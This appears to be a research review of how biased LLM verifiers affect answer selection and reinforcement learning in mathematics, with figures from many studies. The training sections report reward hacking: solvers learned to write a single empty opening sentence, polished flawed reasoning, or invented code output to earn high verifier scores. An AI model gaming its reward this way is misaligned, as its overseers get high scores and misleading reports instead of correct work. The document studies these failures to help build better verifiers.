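Choosing solutions with a biased verifier works least well when correct solutions are rare. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 48 candidate proofs for two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted 7. Its verdicts were 85% accurate, yet a system that returned the accepted proofs would have returned only wrong ones. Taking the majority of five judgements did not fix this.

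### Choosing the highest score

1. The solver writes N solutions.
2. The verifier scores each one separately.
3. The system returns the solution with the highest score.

Best-of-N selection picks the highest-scoring candidate solution, so only differences between scores matter. Suppose a correct solution scores 0.70, a flawed one scores 0.45, and the cut-off for acceptance in a separate check is 0.50. A bias that adds 0.10 to both scores leaves the correct solution on top, but the flawed one now passes the cut-off. A bias that adds 0.30 to the flawed solution's score alone puts it above both the cut-off and the correct solution.

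Iyengar found a shift of the first kind when testing 19 reward models. With a fixed cut-off, 16 of them passed wrong MATH-500 answers by Llama-3.1-70B more often than wrong answers by the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. When he reset the cut-off for each solver so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the number fell to 9, about what chance would produce.

A judge's preference for one solver's work does not affect which candidate the judge chooses if that solver wrote every candidate and the preference raises all the scores equally. If the candidates come from several solvers, the preference gives that solver's work an advantage and can change the choice.

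*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) combines a cut-off with a ranking. Its search stops sampling from a model checkpoint once the verifier accepts one of that checkpoint's proofs. Three models from the Nemotron-3-Ultra line then score up to three finalist proofs on a scale from 0 to 7, and the system submits the one with the highest score. Leniency applied equally to all proofs could end the search too early, but it would not change the order of the finalists.

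### Why more candidates can make the choice worse

Suppose 5% of candidates are wrong solutions with a feature that the verifier overrates, such as confident restatements of earlier steps. The chance that a pool of N candidates contains at least one such solution is 1 − 0.95^N.

Suppose 60% of candidates are correct, 35% are wrong in ordinary ways, and the remaining 5% are overrated. The verifier scores overrated solutions highest, then correct ones, then the rest. Best-of-N succeeds only if the pool has a correct solution and no overrated one, which has probability 0.95^N − 0.35^N. The table compares this accuracy with that of resampling, where the verifier accepts both overrated and correct solutions, and of a majority vote, which returns the most common final answer without using a verifier. The vote column shows the worst case, in which all wrong solutions share one answer.

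| N | At least one overrated solution | Best-of-N correct | Resampling correct | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.5% | 80% | 91% | 65% |
| 16 | 56.0% | 44% | 92% | 79% |
| 64 | 96.2% | 4% | 92% | 95% |

Best-of-N accuracy peaks here at 81% with three candidates and falls with each additional candidate. Resampling is safer because it treats an overrated solution like any other accepted solution, whereas best-of-N favors the most overrated one. Iyengar shows more generally that, as N grows, best-of-N accuracy approaches the share of correct solutions among those with the very highest scores, however good the verifier is on the rest.

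The highest scores from real verifiers can be much more reliable than in this example. Iyengar reports that choosing the candidate with the highest combined score from a large set of verifiers gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500 with 4 to 64 candidates, compared with about 81% when choosing by judges' accept-or-reject verdicts.

The 5% calculation assumes that every candidate has the same chance of being overrated, independently of the other candidates and of the problem. In practice, a solver tends to repeat an error on some problems and never make it on others. If overrated errors make up 10% of candidates on half the problems and never occur on the rest, the chance that at least one appears among N = 64 candidates is about 50% instead of 96.2%. If they make up all the candidates on 5% of problems and never occur on the rest, the chance is 5% for any N.

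The same unevenness limits how often a pool contains a correct solution. Llama-3-8B solved the average problem in Iyengar's MATH sample 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct solution for 96% of them, but the rates measured for individual problems imply 61%.

Asking more judges does not remove a bias tied to particular solutions. In Iyengar's MATH-500 data, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority vote of nine calls, each to a randomly chosen judge, instead of using a single call raised acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. The change in the share of problems solved ranged from −0.3 to +0.1 percentage points.

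### Pairwise tournaments

1. The solver writes N solutions, and the system pairs them off.
2. A judge compares the two solutions in each pair, and the winner goes through to the next round.
3. The rounds continue until one solution remains.

General leniency matters little in a tournament because the judge has to choose one solution over another. Style bias still matters, and so does position bias, which wasn't a concern before. A wrong solution that beats every opponent wins whenever it is in the pool, so the 5% calculation still applies.

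In a single-elimination tournament, the only correct solution among 8 candidates must win three matches, and among 64 it must win six. If the judge picks it in 83% of matches, independently each time, it wins the tournament 57% of the time with 8 candidates and 33% with 64. The matches are not independent if many of the wrong solutions share the same persuasive error.

Guan and Du decide each match between two solutions by a vote over five prompts given to one judge model. For mathematics, the prompts ask about units, overall quality and clarity, mistakes, domain knowledge and edge cases. The model answers each prompt twice, with the solutions in both orders, and if the two verdicts conflict, that prompt's vote is chosen at random. Treating conflicts as abstentions would be safer. Suppose two prompts consistently favour the correct solution and the other three give verdicts that change with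 the order. With random votes, the correct solution loses one match in eight, because all three random votes go against it. With abstentions, it always wins.

The clarity prompt also asks which solution is "more comprehensive and well-explained", so one of the five votes rewards style by design. Guan and Du did not test whether this makes polished wrong solutions more likely to be chosen.

They compared the tournament with three other ways of choosing among eight solutions. In approval voting, the judge looks at one solution at a time and approves or rejects it on each of the same five aspects, and the solution with the most approvals wins. GPT-5-mini judged the solutions by GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-8B, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged those by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

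| Solver and problems | Majority vote | Reward model | Approval voting | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, AIME | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.7% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HMMT | 50.5% | 50.5% | 50.5% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.2, AIME | 66.0% | 68.0% | 78.0% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.2, HMMT | 26.9% | 30.1% | 36.6% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME | 21.3% | 24.0% | 28.7% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, HMMT | 7.5% | 6.5% | 7.5% | 10.8% |

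The tournament came first in every row. Its lead over the majority vote is clear for GPT-5.2, with 95% intervals of 10.7 to 22.7 points on AIME and 4.3 to 21.5 on HMMT. Its lead over approval voting is less certain, since only one of the four comparisons that Guan and Du tested, GPT-5.2 on AIME, has an interval that excludes zero. The random pairing of candidates also affects the result. Over five pairings, GPT-5.2's HMMT result ranged from 36.6% to 40.9%, a wider spread than the tournament's lead over approval voting.

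Comparison alone did not produce the gain. When Guan and Du replaced the five aspects with five repetitions of a general question about which solution was better, GPT-5.2 fell to 69.3% on AIME and 31.2% on HMMT. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to 95.3% and 49.5%, slightly below the majority vote.

With eight candidates, the tournament requires 70 calls (7 matches × 5 prompts × 2 orders), each containing two solutions. Approval voting requires 40 calls, each containing one solution. The verifier therefore processes 3.5 times as much solution text in the tournament, and this ratio approaches four as the number of candidates grows. The tournament's rounds must also run one after another.

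For proofs, the evidence does not favour comparing candidates over scoring each one separately. Ma and colleagues found that their grader, which scores each proof separately, beat both a knockout tournament and a comparison of all pairs. Mahdavi and colleagues found that neither all-pairs comparison nor separate scoring was consistently better. One of their two test sets had only 29 problems.

For large pools, they recommend combining a knockout with repeated scoring. On one Olympiad problem, a knockout cut 256 proofs to 16, and the judge then scored each remaining proof 32 times. That takes 240 comparisons and 512 judgements, while comparing all pairs would take 32,640 comparisons. The combined method chose a correct proof in half of the runs, and the knockout alone never did.

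### What best-of-N accuracy says about a verifier

Researchers often test a process reward model by having it choose among N solutions and counting how many chosen answers are right. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) showed that this test can overrate a model that misses faulty steps. A tolerant model gets credit for choosing the earlier solution that discards the root 1 "because it is odd", because the solution's final answer is right. A strict model gets no credit for finding the error, and loses a point if it then picks a solution with a wrong answer.

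Zhang and colleagues compared models' best-of-8 accuracy, averaged over seven benchmarks, with their ability to find the first error in ProcessBench solutions. The first three models in the table share a 7-billion-parameter base and differ in their training labels.

| Verifier | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from sampled continuations | 65.9% | 40.1% |
| Labels from a language model judge | 65.3% | 46.5% |
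| Human labels | 64.9% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an outcome reward model | 68.9% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model | 69.3% | 78.3% |

The two measures rank the first three in opposite orders, although the best-of-8 differences are small and the human-labelled set was less than a third the size of the others. The contrast is clearer for the two larger models, which are almost equal at best-of-8 even though one scores twice as high as the other at finding errors. On ProcessBench solutions with right answers and faulty steps, the process reward models from other developers caught at most 28% of the errors on average.

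Newer results also show that a judge can improve on one kind of measure with little change in the other. When Mahdavi and colleagues trained a Qwen3-30B judge on human verdicts about proofs, its F1 score on a separate set of proofs rose from 37% to 69%. On problems with known answers, the share of accepted solutions that had the right answer rose only from 60% to 63%.

*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) reports, from experiments on questions about videos, that a verifier can beat the majority vote by solving the question itself, without judging the candidates well. A test of verifiers on mathematics should therefore also record how often the verifier answers correctly when it sees no candidates.

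### When a majority vote does better

A majority vote is immune to the verifier's biases, but it fails when the solver's most common answer is wrong, and it cannot choose among proofs that have no final answer. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, give a rule for when a verifier's acceptance of a less common answer should overturn the vote. If an answer with a given number of votes is correct with probability q, its odds are q/(1 − q). The verifier should overturn the vote only if

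TPR / FPR > odds of the leading answer / odds of the challenger.

On their GSM8K development problems, with four samples each, answers with three votes were correct 77.8% of the time and answers with one vote 9.7%, an odds ratio of about 32. To justify overturning a three-to-one vote, a verifier that accepts 90% of correct solutions would have to accept fewer than 2.8% of wrong ones. If it accepted 40% of wrong ones, it would accept correct solutions only 2.25 times as often as wrong ones, which is enough to break a tie but not to overturn a lead. A modest style bias can therefore make a good verifier too weak to overturn a three-to-one vote. If the bias raises its false acceptance rate from 2% to 5%, this ratio drops from 45 to 18, below the required 32.

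Agrawal and colleagues tested solvers with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Either the solver itself or the much larger gpt-oss-120b checked the candidate solutions, using the same structured prompt. In another test, gpt-oss-120b reasoned freely before choosing.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
| Solver checks its own solutions | 85.1% | 54.1% | 21.8% |
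| gpt-oss-120b, structured prompt | 93.5% | 62.3% | 27.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, free reasoning | 94.1% | 66.0% | 36.7% |

The solvers' own checks had ratios of only 1.6 on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH-500, so the rule predicts that they will do worse than the vote. This does not establish self-preference, because gpt-oss-120b also differs from the solvers in size and reasoning training. Agrawal and colleagues did not measure how well gpt-oss-120b solves the problems alone, so some of its advantage may come from solving instead of selecting. Self-checking can also beat the vote, as in Guan and Du's tournament, where GPT-5-mini chose among its own AIME solutions with 64.7% accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the vote.

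A verifier helps little when most candidates are already correct. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares a verifier with voting on 32 samples per GSM8K problem. When most samples were correct, voting chose the right answer 99.7% of the time and the verifier 92.7%. The verifier did better than voting when correct samples were the minority. Across all problems with both correct and incorrect samples, the verifier was right 76.5% of the time and voting 75.4%.

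*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports a similar pattern with 12 candidates from Qwen3-235B. On MATH-500, the vote was right 95.2% of the time. Three of four trained verifiers did worse (92.8% to 94.6%), and so did the solver when it scored its own candidates (93.2%). On 30 harder problems from AIME 2024, the vote was right only 36.7% of the time, while the best trained verifier, AceMath-72B, reached 56.7%, the highest score possible with those candidates.

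Developers can also combine the two methods by adding up the verifier's scores for each final answer and returning the answer with the highest total. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026) reports that, with 128 candidates, choosing the highest-scoring candidate was more than 10 points less accurate on average than this weighted vote. The invented pool shows why. If overrated solutions score 1.0, correct ones 0.7 and other wrong ones 0.3, then 100 typical candidates give the correct answer a total of 42. The wrong solutions total only 15.5, even if they all reach the same answer.

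## Training a model on a biased verifier's scores

When a biased verifier is used to select among candidate solutions, it affects only which of the solver's solutions is chosen. In reinforcement learning, the verifier's scores also change the solver, which then writes more of whatever the verifier overrates. The verifier then scores those new solutions.

### How a score becomes a reward

A widely used training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, set out along with its alternatives. One round works like this:

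1. The solver writes a group of solutions to one problem.
2. The verifier scores each solution, and the score is the solution's reward.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The outcome is the solution's advantage.
4. The program adjusts the solver so that solutions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

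If every solution in the group earns the same reward, the solver learns nothing from that problem.

The correct answer influences training only through the verifier. Suppose four solutions to √(x+3) = x − 3 all keep the false root. Three score 0.80, and the fourth, which restates its earlier steps, scores 0.84. The advantages are −0.58 for each of the first three and +1.73 for the fourth. They would be the same if the fourth solution were correct and scored 1.00, so a bias of 0.04 can reinforce a wrong solution as strongly as a correct one.

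Some versions of the method leave out the division by the standard deviation, but a small bias can still grow over repeated rounds of training. Suppose 1% of solutions have a feature that the verifier overrates, and each round raises the odds of that feature by 10%. After 50 rounds, 54% of solutions have it, and after 100 rounds, 99% do. A style test run on ordinary solutions before training could easily miss the bias, because only 1% of them have the feature at that point.

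### Two training runs with process reward models

Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, on problems from AIME 2024, using the score from a process reward model as the only reward. They ran the experiment with two process reward models and tracked both the trained model's reward and its true accuracy.

| | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B |
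|---|---|---|
| What the model learned to estimate | The chance of reaching a correct answer from each step | Whether each step is correct |
| Reward for a solution | Score of the last step | Lowest step score |
| Reward during training | Rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | Reached 1.0 within 100 training steps |
| Accuracy on AIME 2024 | Near zero, with a peak of 3% to 4% | Fell to 0% |
| What the solver learned to write | Elaborate but flawed reasoning | One opening sentence |

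AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the peak in the Skywork run amounts to about one solved problem.

In the Qwen run, the solver ended up answering every problem with a sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then stopping. That sentence contains no false step, so a model that looks for the first error finds none, and the lowest step score stays high. The reward measured the absence of errors, which an empty solution achieves more reliably than an attempt at a hard problem. Text written to fool verifiers can also mislead them. This reward model had largely resisted such text, so that resistance does not guarantee that a verifier is safe to use in training.

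The flat accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model of this size solves almost no AIME problems and even a perfect verifier would have found few correct solutions to reward. Tiwari and colleagues report no comparison run with correct rewards to show how much the solver could have learned. The high rewards are still evidence against the verifiers. The Skywork score is supposed to estimate the chance of success, but it averaged more than 0.8 for a solver that succeeded at most 4% of the time.

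*Checking the Checkers*, the October 2026 review of noisy verifiers, describes a similar failure with a solver that could do the problems. A process reward model scored whole solutions during training, and the 1.5-billion-parameter solver's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2%.

Combining step scores with a reward for the correct final answer does not necessarily help. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) tested two ways of doing this on problems with images. Both gave lower accuracy on 500 test problems than the final-answer reward alone, and the solver wrote shorter solutions with fewer steps. The researchers attribute this to the reward model's training labels, which tend to mark every step after the first error as wrong. The reward model therefore learned to give late steps lower scores, and the solver learned to stop early. This bias favors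 shorter solutions, the opposite of the length bias in CoLD. The same reward model remained good at choosing the best of several solutions throughout training, so a good best-of-N result does not show that a verifier's scores will work as training rewards.

### How much of the reward came from style

To find out what the solver had learned from the Skywork run, Tiwari and colleagues gave it problems from AIME 2025, which it had not trained on. They then reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics and scored them again.

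| Solutions | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the mean reward by 0.395. Rewording removed 0.169 of that gain (43%), and Tiwari and colleagues attribute this part to style. They call the remaining 0.226 the content component.

That drop is far larger than the 0.02 points that ordinary solutions lost when reworded under the larger Skywork model, although the two reward models differ in size. Training rewarded the solver for wordings that the verifier overrates, whereas the ordinary solutions came from solvers that had never trained against it.

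The name "content component" is misleading if it suggests better mathematics. The solver got almost nothing right on its training problems, so most of the gain that survived rewording must have gone to wrong solutions too. Some of that gain may also come from style. Rewording changes phrases and sentences but can leave the number of steps, their order and the amount of detail unchanged, and a verifier may score solutions too highly because of any of these. If so, the 43% figure underestimates style's share of the gain.

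The estimate could also be too high, because rewording might lower the score of any solution, trained or not. Rewording the solutions from before training would test this, but that control is missing. If their mean score had dropped by 0.02, to 0.226, the gain among reworded solutions would be 0.246 and the share due to wording 38%. The estimate also comes from one small solver, one reward model and one competition, and has no published margin of error. It is good evidence that the solver exploited wording, but the percentage should not be applied to other verifiers.

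### False acceptance, false rejection and the speed of learning

Process reward models give graded scores, but many training set-ups use a verifier that only accepts or rejects each solution, for a reward of 1 or 0. The balance between how often it accepts wrong solutions and how often it rejects correct ones then matters. *Checking the Checkers* collects these error rates for several mathematical verifiers. Two of the rows below come from *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025). J is the share of correct solutions accepted minus the share of wrong solutions accepted. This difference also determines whether verifier gain is positive.

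| Verifier | Test problems | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model verifier | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | GSM8K | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | GSM8K | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 |

The GSM8K rates are not directly comparable with the others because El Mansouri and colleagues made their wrong solutions by changing numbers in correct ones. These errors may be easier to catch than a solver's real mistakes.

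Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what such errors do to training if they strike at random, so that every wrong solution has the same chance of acceptance and every correct one the same chance of rejection. If q is the share of all solutions that the verifier accepts, the average advantage of correct solutions exceeds that of wrong ones by

J / √(q(1 − q)).

Correct solutions become more common during training when J is positive and less common when it is negative. When J is zero, training drifts. An experiment on programming tasks tested this by flipping a reliable checker's verdicts at chosen rates. The solver's initial score was 12.8%.

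| J | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The two rows with J = 0.3 differ only in the type of error, and false acceptances do slightly more harm. The formula explains why and shows when to expect the reverse. For a solver that is right 13% of the time, the verifier that only makes false rejections accepts 4% of all solutions. Because acceptances are so rare, each one carries more weight, and the formula gives 1.55. The verifier that only makes false acceptances accepts 74% of all solutions, most of them wrong, and the formula gives 0.68. For a solver that is right 87% of the time, the two values swap. At equal J, then, random false acceptances slow learning more than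 random false rejections do on problems the solver usually fails, and less on problems it usually solves.

Very strict verifiers have another drawback for weak solvers, which the formula leaves out because it describes averages over many solutions. If the verifier accepts only 4% of solutions, about 73% of groups of eight contain no accepted solution, and the solver learns nothing from those groups.

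Measured error rates can also be a poor guide to which reward model will train the better solver. El Mansouri and colleagues trained two small solvers on GSM8K with each of the reward models in the table. Both solvers were less accurate when trained with AceMath-7B-RM, even though it has the lower false acceptance rate and the higher J. Llama-3.2-1B reached 52.5% accuracy with it and 64.0% with the more lenient model, while Qwen3-0.6B reached 70.9% and 72.6%. One possible reason is that the error rates, measured on altered numbers, do not reflect how the reward models score the solvers' own mistakes. Another is that the false rejections fell on particular kinds of correct solution rather than at random.

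Researchers also disagree about whether random errors only delay learning. Rad and colleagues predict that a solver will eventually reach the same accuracy whenever J is positive. But many developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and El Mansouri and colleagues prove that random errors then lower the final accuracy. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the prediction on GSM8K with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that the accuracy gap persisted even when the solver wrote many more solutions per problem. With a fixed budget, it is safer to expect some permanent loss of accuracy.

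### Errors that the solver can learn to trigger

Leniency that applies equally to all wrong solutions behaves much like random error, because the solver can't do anything to attract it. If the verifier favors a particular style, though, the solver can raise its scores by adopting that style. *Checking the Checkers* concludes from 58 studies that whether the solver can exploit a bias in this way predicts the outcome of training better than the verifier's error rate does.

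Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) report the clearest experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two solvers on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can check every answer, and built specific faults into the checker. When the checker had no faults, the solvers' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

When a checker wrongly rejected correct answers in a particular format, it only delayed learning, because the solver stopped using that format. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English did not stop progress. It rejected nearly all correct answers until one solver switched to Chinese.

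False acceptances did lasting damage to the solver's accuracy. When the checker accepted answers that were only close to correct, its false acceptance rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps. Almost every solution then earned the full reward, so the solver had little to learn from and its accuracy levelled off. When the checker accepted any solution containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with the intact checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%.

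The words had different effects because each tended to appear with a different kind of solution. Solutions that opened with "Certainly" continued with normal reasoning. Solutions that mentioned Python contained code that nobody ran, followed by an invented output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage, the average advantage that solutions with the trigger would earn from a perfect verifier. Experiments with many three-word triggers showed the following pattern.

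| Trigger at the start of training | Solutions with it are better than average | Solutions with it are worse than average |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Accuracy levels off too low | Accuracy collapses |
| Rare | The trigger spreads, and accuracy levels off too low | The trigger usually dies out |

By this reasoning, a verifier will waste training if it overrates a harmless phrase, but it can destroy the solver's ability if it overrates a habit incompatible with correct work. The empty sentence in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment is such a habit, since a solution without an answer can't be right. It probably spread so easily because the solver produced almost no correct solutions to compete with it for reward.

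The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how much it harmed training. When Egashira and colleagues narrowed the range of accepted near misses to one side of the correct answer, the verifier wrongly accepted fewer answers at the start, but training results were worse. They suggest that the one-sided range taught the solver to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

Training on a flawed verifier's scores does not always increase the share of false acceptances. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tasks whose tests let some wrong programs through. Over training, the share of false acceptances stayed flat in two model families and fell slightly in the third. The faults were in existing tests and were not triggers planted by an experimenter. The solvers apparently found no easy way to produce more false acceptances.

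For mathematical answers, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compares rule-based checkers with language model verifiers. The rule-based checkers mostly erred by rejecting correct answers. The language models were more accurate on a fixed test set but easier to exploit in training, where the reward rose without a matching rise in real performance. The less accurate rule-based checkers could therefore be the safer source of reward, because their false rejections did not reward wrong answers that the solver could learn to repeat. False rejections still hurt training, though. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which repairing a rule-based checker's false rejections raised final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%.

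These results are hard to generalize because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that train a solver use a Qwen model, and some Qwen models have probably seen the test problems. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Training with random rewards raised the same Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A higher MATH-500 score after training on a biased verifier is therefore little evidence that the verifier was good enough.

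The verifier's error rates also change as the solver does. In one experiment that the review cites, a verifier's false acceptance rate rose from 32% to 83% as the solutions came from stronger models. The experiment compared different solvers without training any, but a solver in training also grows stronger and changes its style. A developer can track the change by regularly checking a sample of the solver's current solutions against known answers and recording both error rates next to the reward.

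## Reducing bias in a verifier

The easiest way to improve a verifier is to change its prompts, which requires no training. Other remedies need a marking scheme for every problem, thousands of labelled solutions, or independent evidence from people and proof checkers. Three earlier remedies each target one bias: asking for a comparison in both orders, using a verifier from another model family, and subtracting the effect of length as CoLD does. Most of the methods below mainly reduce leniency, but a stricter verifier can still prefer a style, a position or its own work.

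### Combining several prompts

A stricter prompt alone is a poor remedy. When Naik and colleagues prompted models to check proofs severely, step by step, the models rejected many more correct proofs, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3 points.

The smaller models had two common ways of missing an error. They repeated the flawed argument as if that confirmed it, or they supplied a missing justification themselves and never reported the gap. Naik and colleagues searched for prompts that would prevent this:

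1. GPT-5 Mini described the error in each of 140 flawed proofs, with a correct proof and a marking scheme to help it. The researchers checked 15 of these descriptions.
2. Claude Code, a coding agent, wrote a set of prompts.
3. GPT-OSS-120B checked the proofs with each prompt, and a further call compared the errors it reported with the descriptions.
4. Claude Code revised the prompts until nearly every flawed proof had at least one prompt that exposed its error.

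The 12 resulting prompts use different tactics. One has the model try to repair the proof and reject it if it needs real changes, which uses the model's tendency to fill gaps to detect flaws. Another has the model look for counterexamples to every stated lemma. The prompts work better for some models than others. With all 12, Qwen3.5-35B flagged only 90 of the 140 flawed proofs.

Used individually, these prompts rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs. Requiring every prompt to accept a proof would reject even more. Suppose each of 12 prompts independently rejects 10% of correct proofs and 60% of flawed ones. A correct proof would then pass all 12 only 28% of the time. If a proof instead needs at least eight of the 12 votes to be accepted, over 99% of correct proofs pass and about 94% of flawed ones fail. Real votes are correlated, so the actual gain is smaller.

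A second search therefore aimed for balanced accuracy. It tuned prompts and voting rules on 200 proofs, and the researchers then used 400 others to choose among the best candidates. The final ensemble runs a general grading prompt five times and seven specialised prompts once each, and accepts a proof if at least eight of the 12 verdicts are favourable. The specialised prompts are milder than the earlier ones. The sceptical one, for instance, calls for "real flaws, not nitpicks". Both the voting and the milder wording help limit false rejections.

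On one of the three test sets, the ensemble raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%. The share of proofs on which it gave the same verdict three times rose from 76.8% to 92.0%. On another set, GPT-OSS-120B with the ensemble accepted 14% of flawed proofs and rejected 14% of correct ones, but that set includes the 200 proofs used for tuning. Variety among the prompts mattered, since repeating the best single prompt 12 times worked less well than the ensemble, even with the voting threshold chosen afterwards to suit it. Merging all the prompts into one call did no better than an ordinary prompt.

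The ensemble needs 12 calls per proof and several hundred labelled proofs for tuning, but no reference solution. Naik and colleagues did not test whether it reduces position bias, style bias or self-preference. All 12 calls go to the same model, so voting would not remove a preference that appears under every prompt.

### Giving the judge a marking scheme

Ma and colleagues developed ProofGrader, which uses o3 as a judge without any training. The judge reads the proof with a reference solution and a marking scheme, grades the proof five times, and returns the median grade. The table compares single grades from o3 with the experts' grades on a scale from 0 to 7.

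| Material given to o3 besides the proof | Average excess over the experts | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.92 | 1.68 |
| Reference solution | +0.48 | 1.33 |
| Marking scheme | −0.38 | 1.07 |
| Both | −0.01 | 0.96 |

Most of the improvement comes from the marking scheme. Taking the median of five runs reduced the average error to 0.93, from 0.98 for a typical single run.

Ma and colleagues also inspected the 20 proofs whose grades changed most when o3 received the extra material. In 80% of them, a sophisticated presentation hid a fundamental logical error. One proof's grade dropped from 7 points to 1. This suggests that a marking scheme makes a judge less susceptible to polished writing, although only a paired-rewrite test could confirm it.

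The size of the benefit is uncertain because the experts had graded with the same marking schemes. When o3 used a newly generated scheme instead, it agreed less with the experts. Authorship may still matter. Even with both documents, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each made their largest errors on their own proofs, though these figures don't show whether the grades were too high or too low. The schemes must also be supplied. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the ones in this study, and experts judged about 85% of them reasonable.

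A reference solution helps less with yes-or-no verdicts. When Dekoninck and colleagues gave eight models a reference solution, accuracy changed by between −2.7 and +4.7 points, and they describe the gains as not significant.

MABGrader, the method of Ospanov and colleagues, also needs both documents and no training. It treats grading as a choice among eight options:

1. The model writes a defence of each grade from 0 to 7.
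2. The same model rates how fair a defended grade is, and the program converts the rating to a number between 0 and 1.
3. After rating every grade once, the program picks the next grade to rate. It chooses the one with the highest value of m + c√(2 ln t / n), where m is the grade's average rating so far, n is how often the model has rated it, t is the round, and c is a constant.
4. After 16 rounds, the accumulated ratings decide the grade.

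The second term in the formula is large for grades with few ratings, so the program uses its calls on grades that look either promising or uncertain.

Ospanov and colleagues report 26.4% better agreement than ProofGrader. For the comparison, they ran ProofGrader's prompt on four other models and took the most common of 16 grades, so they did not test the original o3 version.

| Model | Kappa, ProofGrader prompt | Kappa, MABGrader | Average excess, ProofGrader prompt | Average excess, MABGrader |
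|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 | −0.71 | −0.60 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 | +2.21 | +0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.63 | +1.33 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 | +1.89 | −0.98 |

The 26.4% is the average of the four relative increases in kappa, one of which is zero. The average absolute increase was 0.10. Leniency dropped markedly for Kimi-K2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, while Qwen3.5-27B went from too generous to too harsh. All of these results are based on 48 solutions to six problems.

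### Training on labelled proofs and steps

Dekoninck and colleagues trained OPC-R1-8B to judge proofs. They started from an open model with 8 billion parameters and used GRPO, rewarding the model when its verdict matched the human label.

| Judge | Accuracy, one verdict | Accuracy, majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70.7% | 71.3% |
| OPC-R1-8B | 83.8% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% |
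| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% |

Voting added 4.3 points for the trained model and 0.6 for the base model. Since voting cancels only random errors, the base model's mistakes were apparently more systematic. In the test set, 36% of the proofs were correct, so a verifier that rejected every proof would have scored 64%. The test proofs came from the same collection as the training data, and the trained model's advantage was smaller on other data, though still present.

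Labeling takes the most effort. The experts worked on the full collection for four weeks, and their labels still contain mistakes. If two experts err independently with probability p, they agree with probability (1 − p)² + p², so their measured agreement of 90.4% implies an error rate of about 5% each.

Synthetic errors are cheaper to produce, and Ospanov and colleagues used them to train two Qwen3.5 models. When the 9-billion-parameter model had a reference solution and marking scheme, training cut its average overscoring from 3.23 points to 0.27 and raised its kappa from 0.02 to 0.35. When the 27-billion-parameter model graded without them, training moved its average from 3.40 points too low to 0.21 too high, but its kappa reached only 0.06, so its grades were still almost unrelated to the quality of the proofs.

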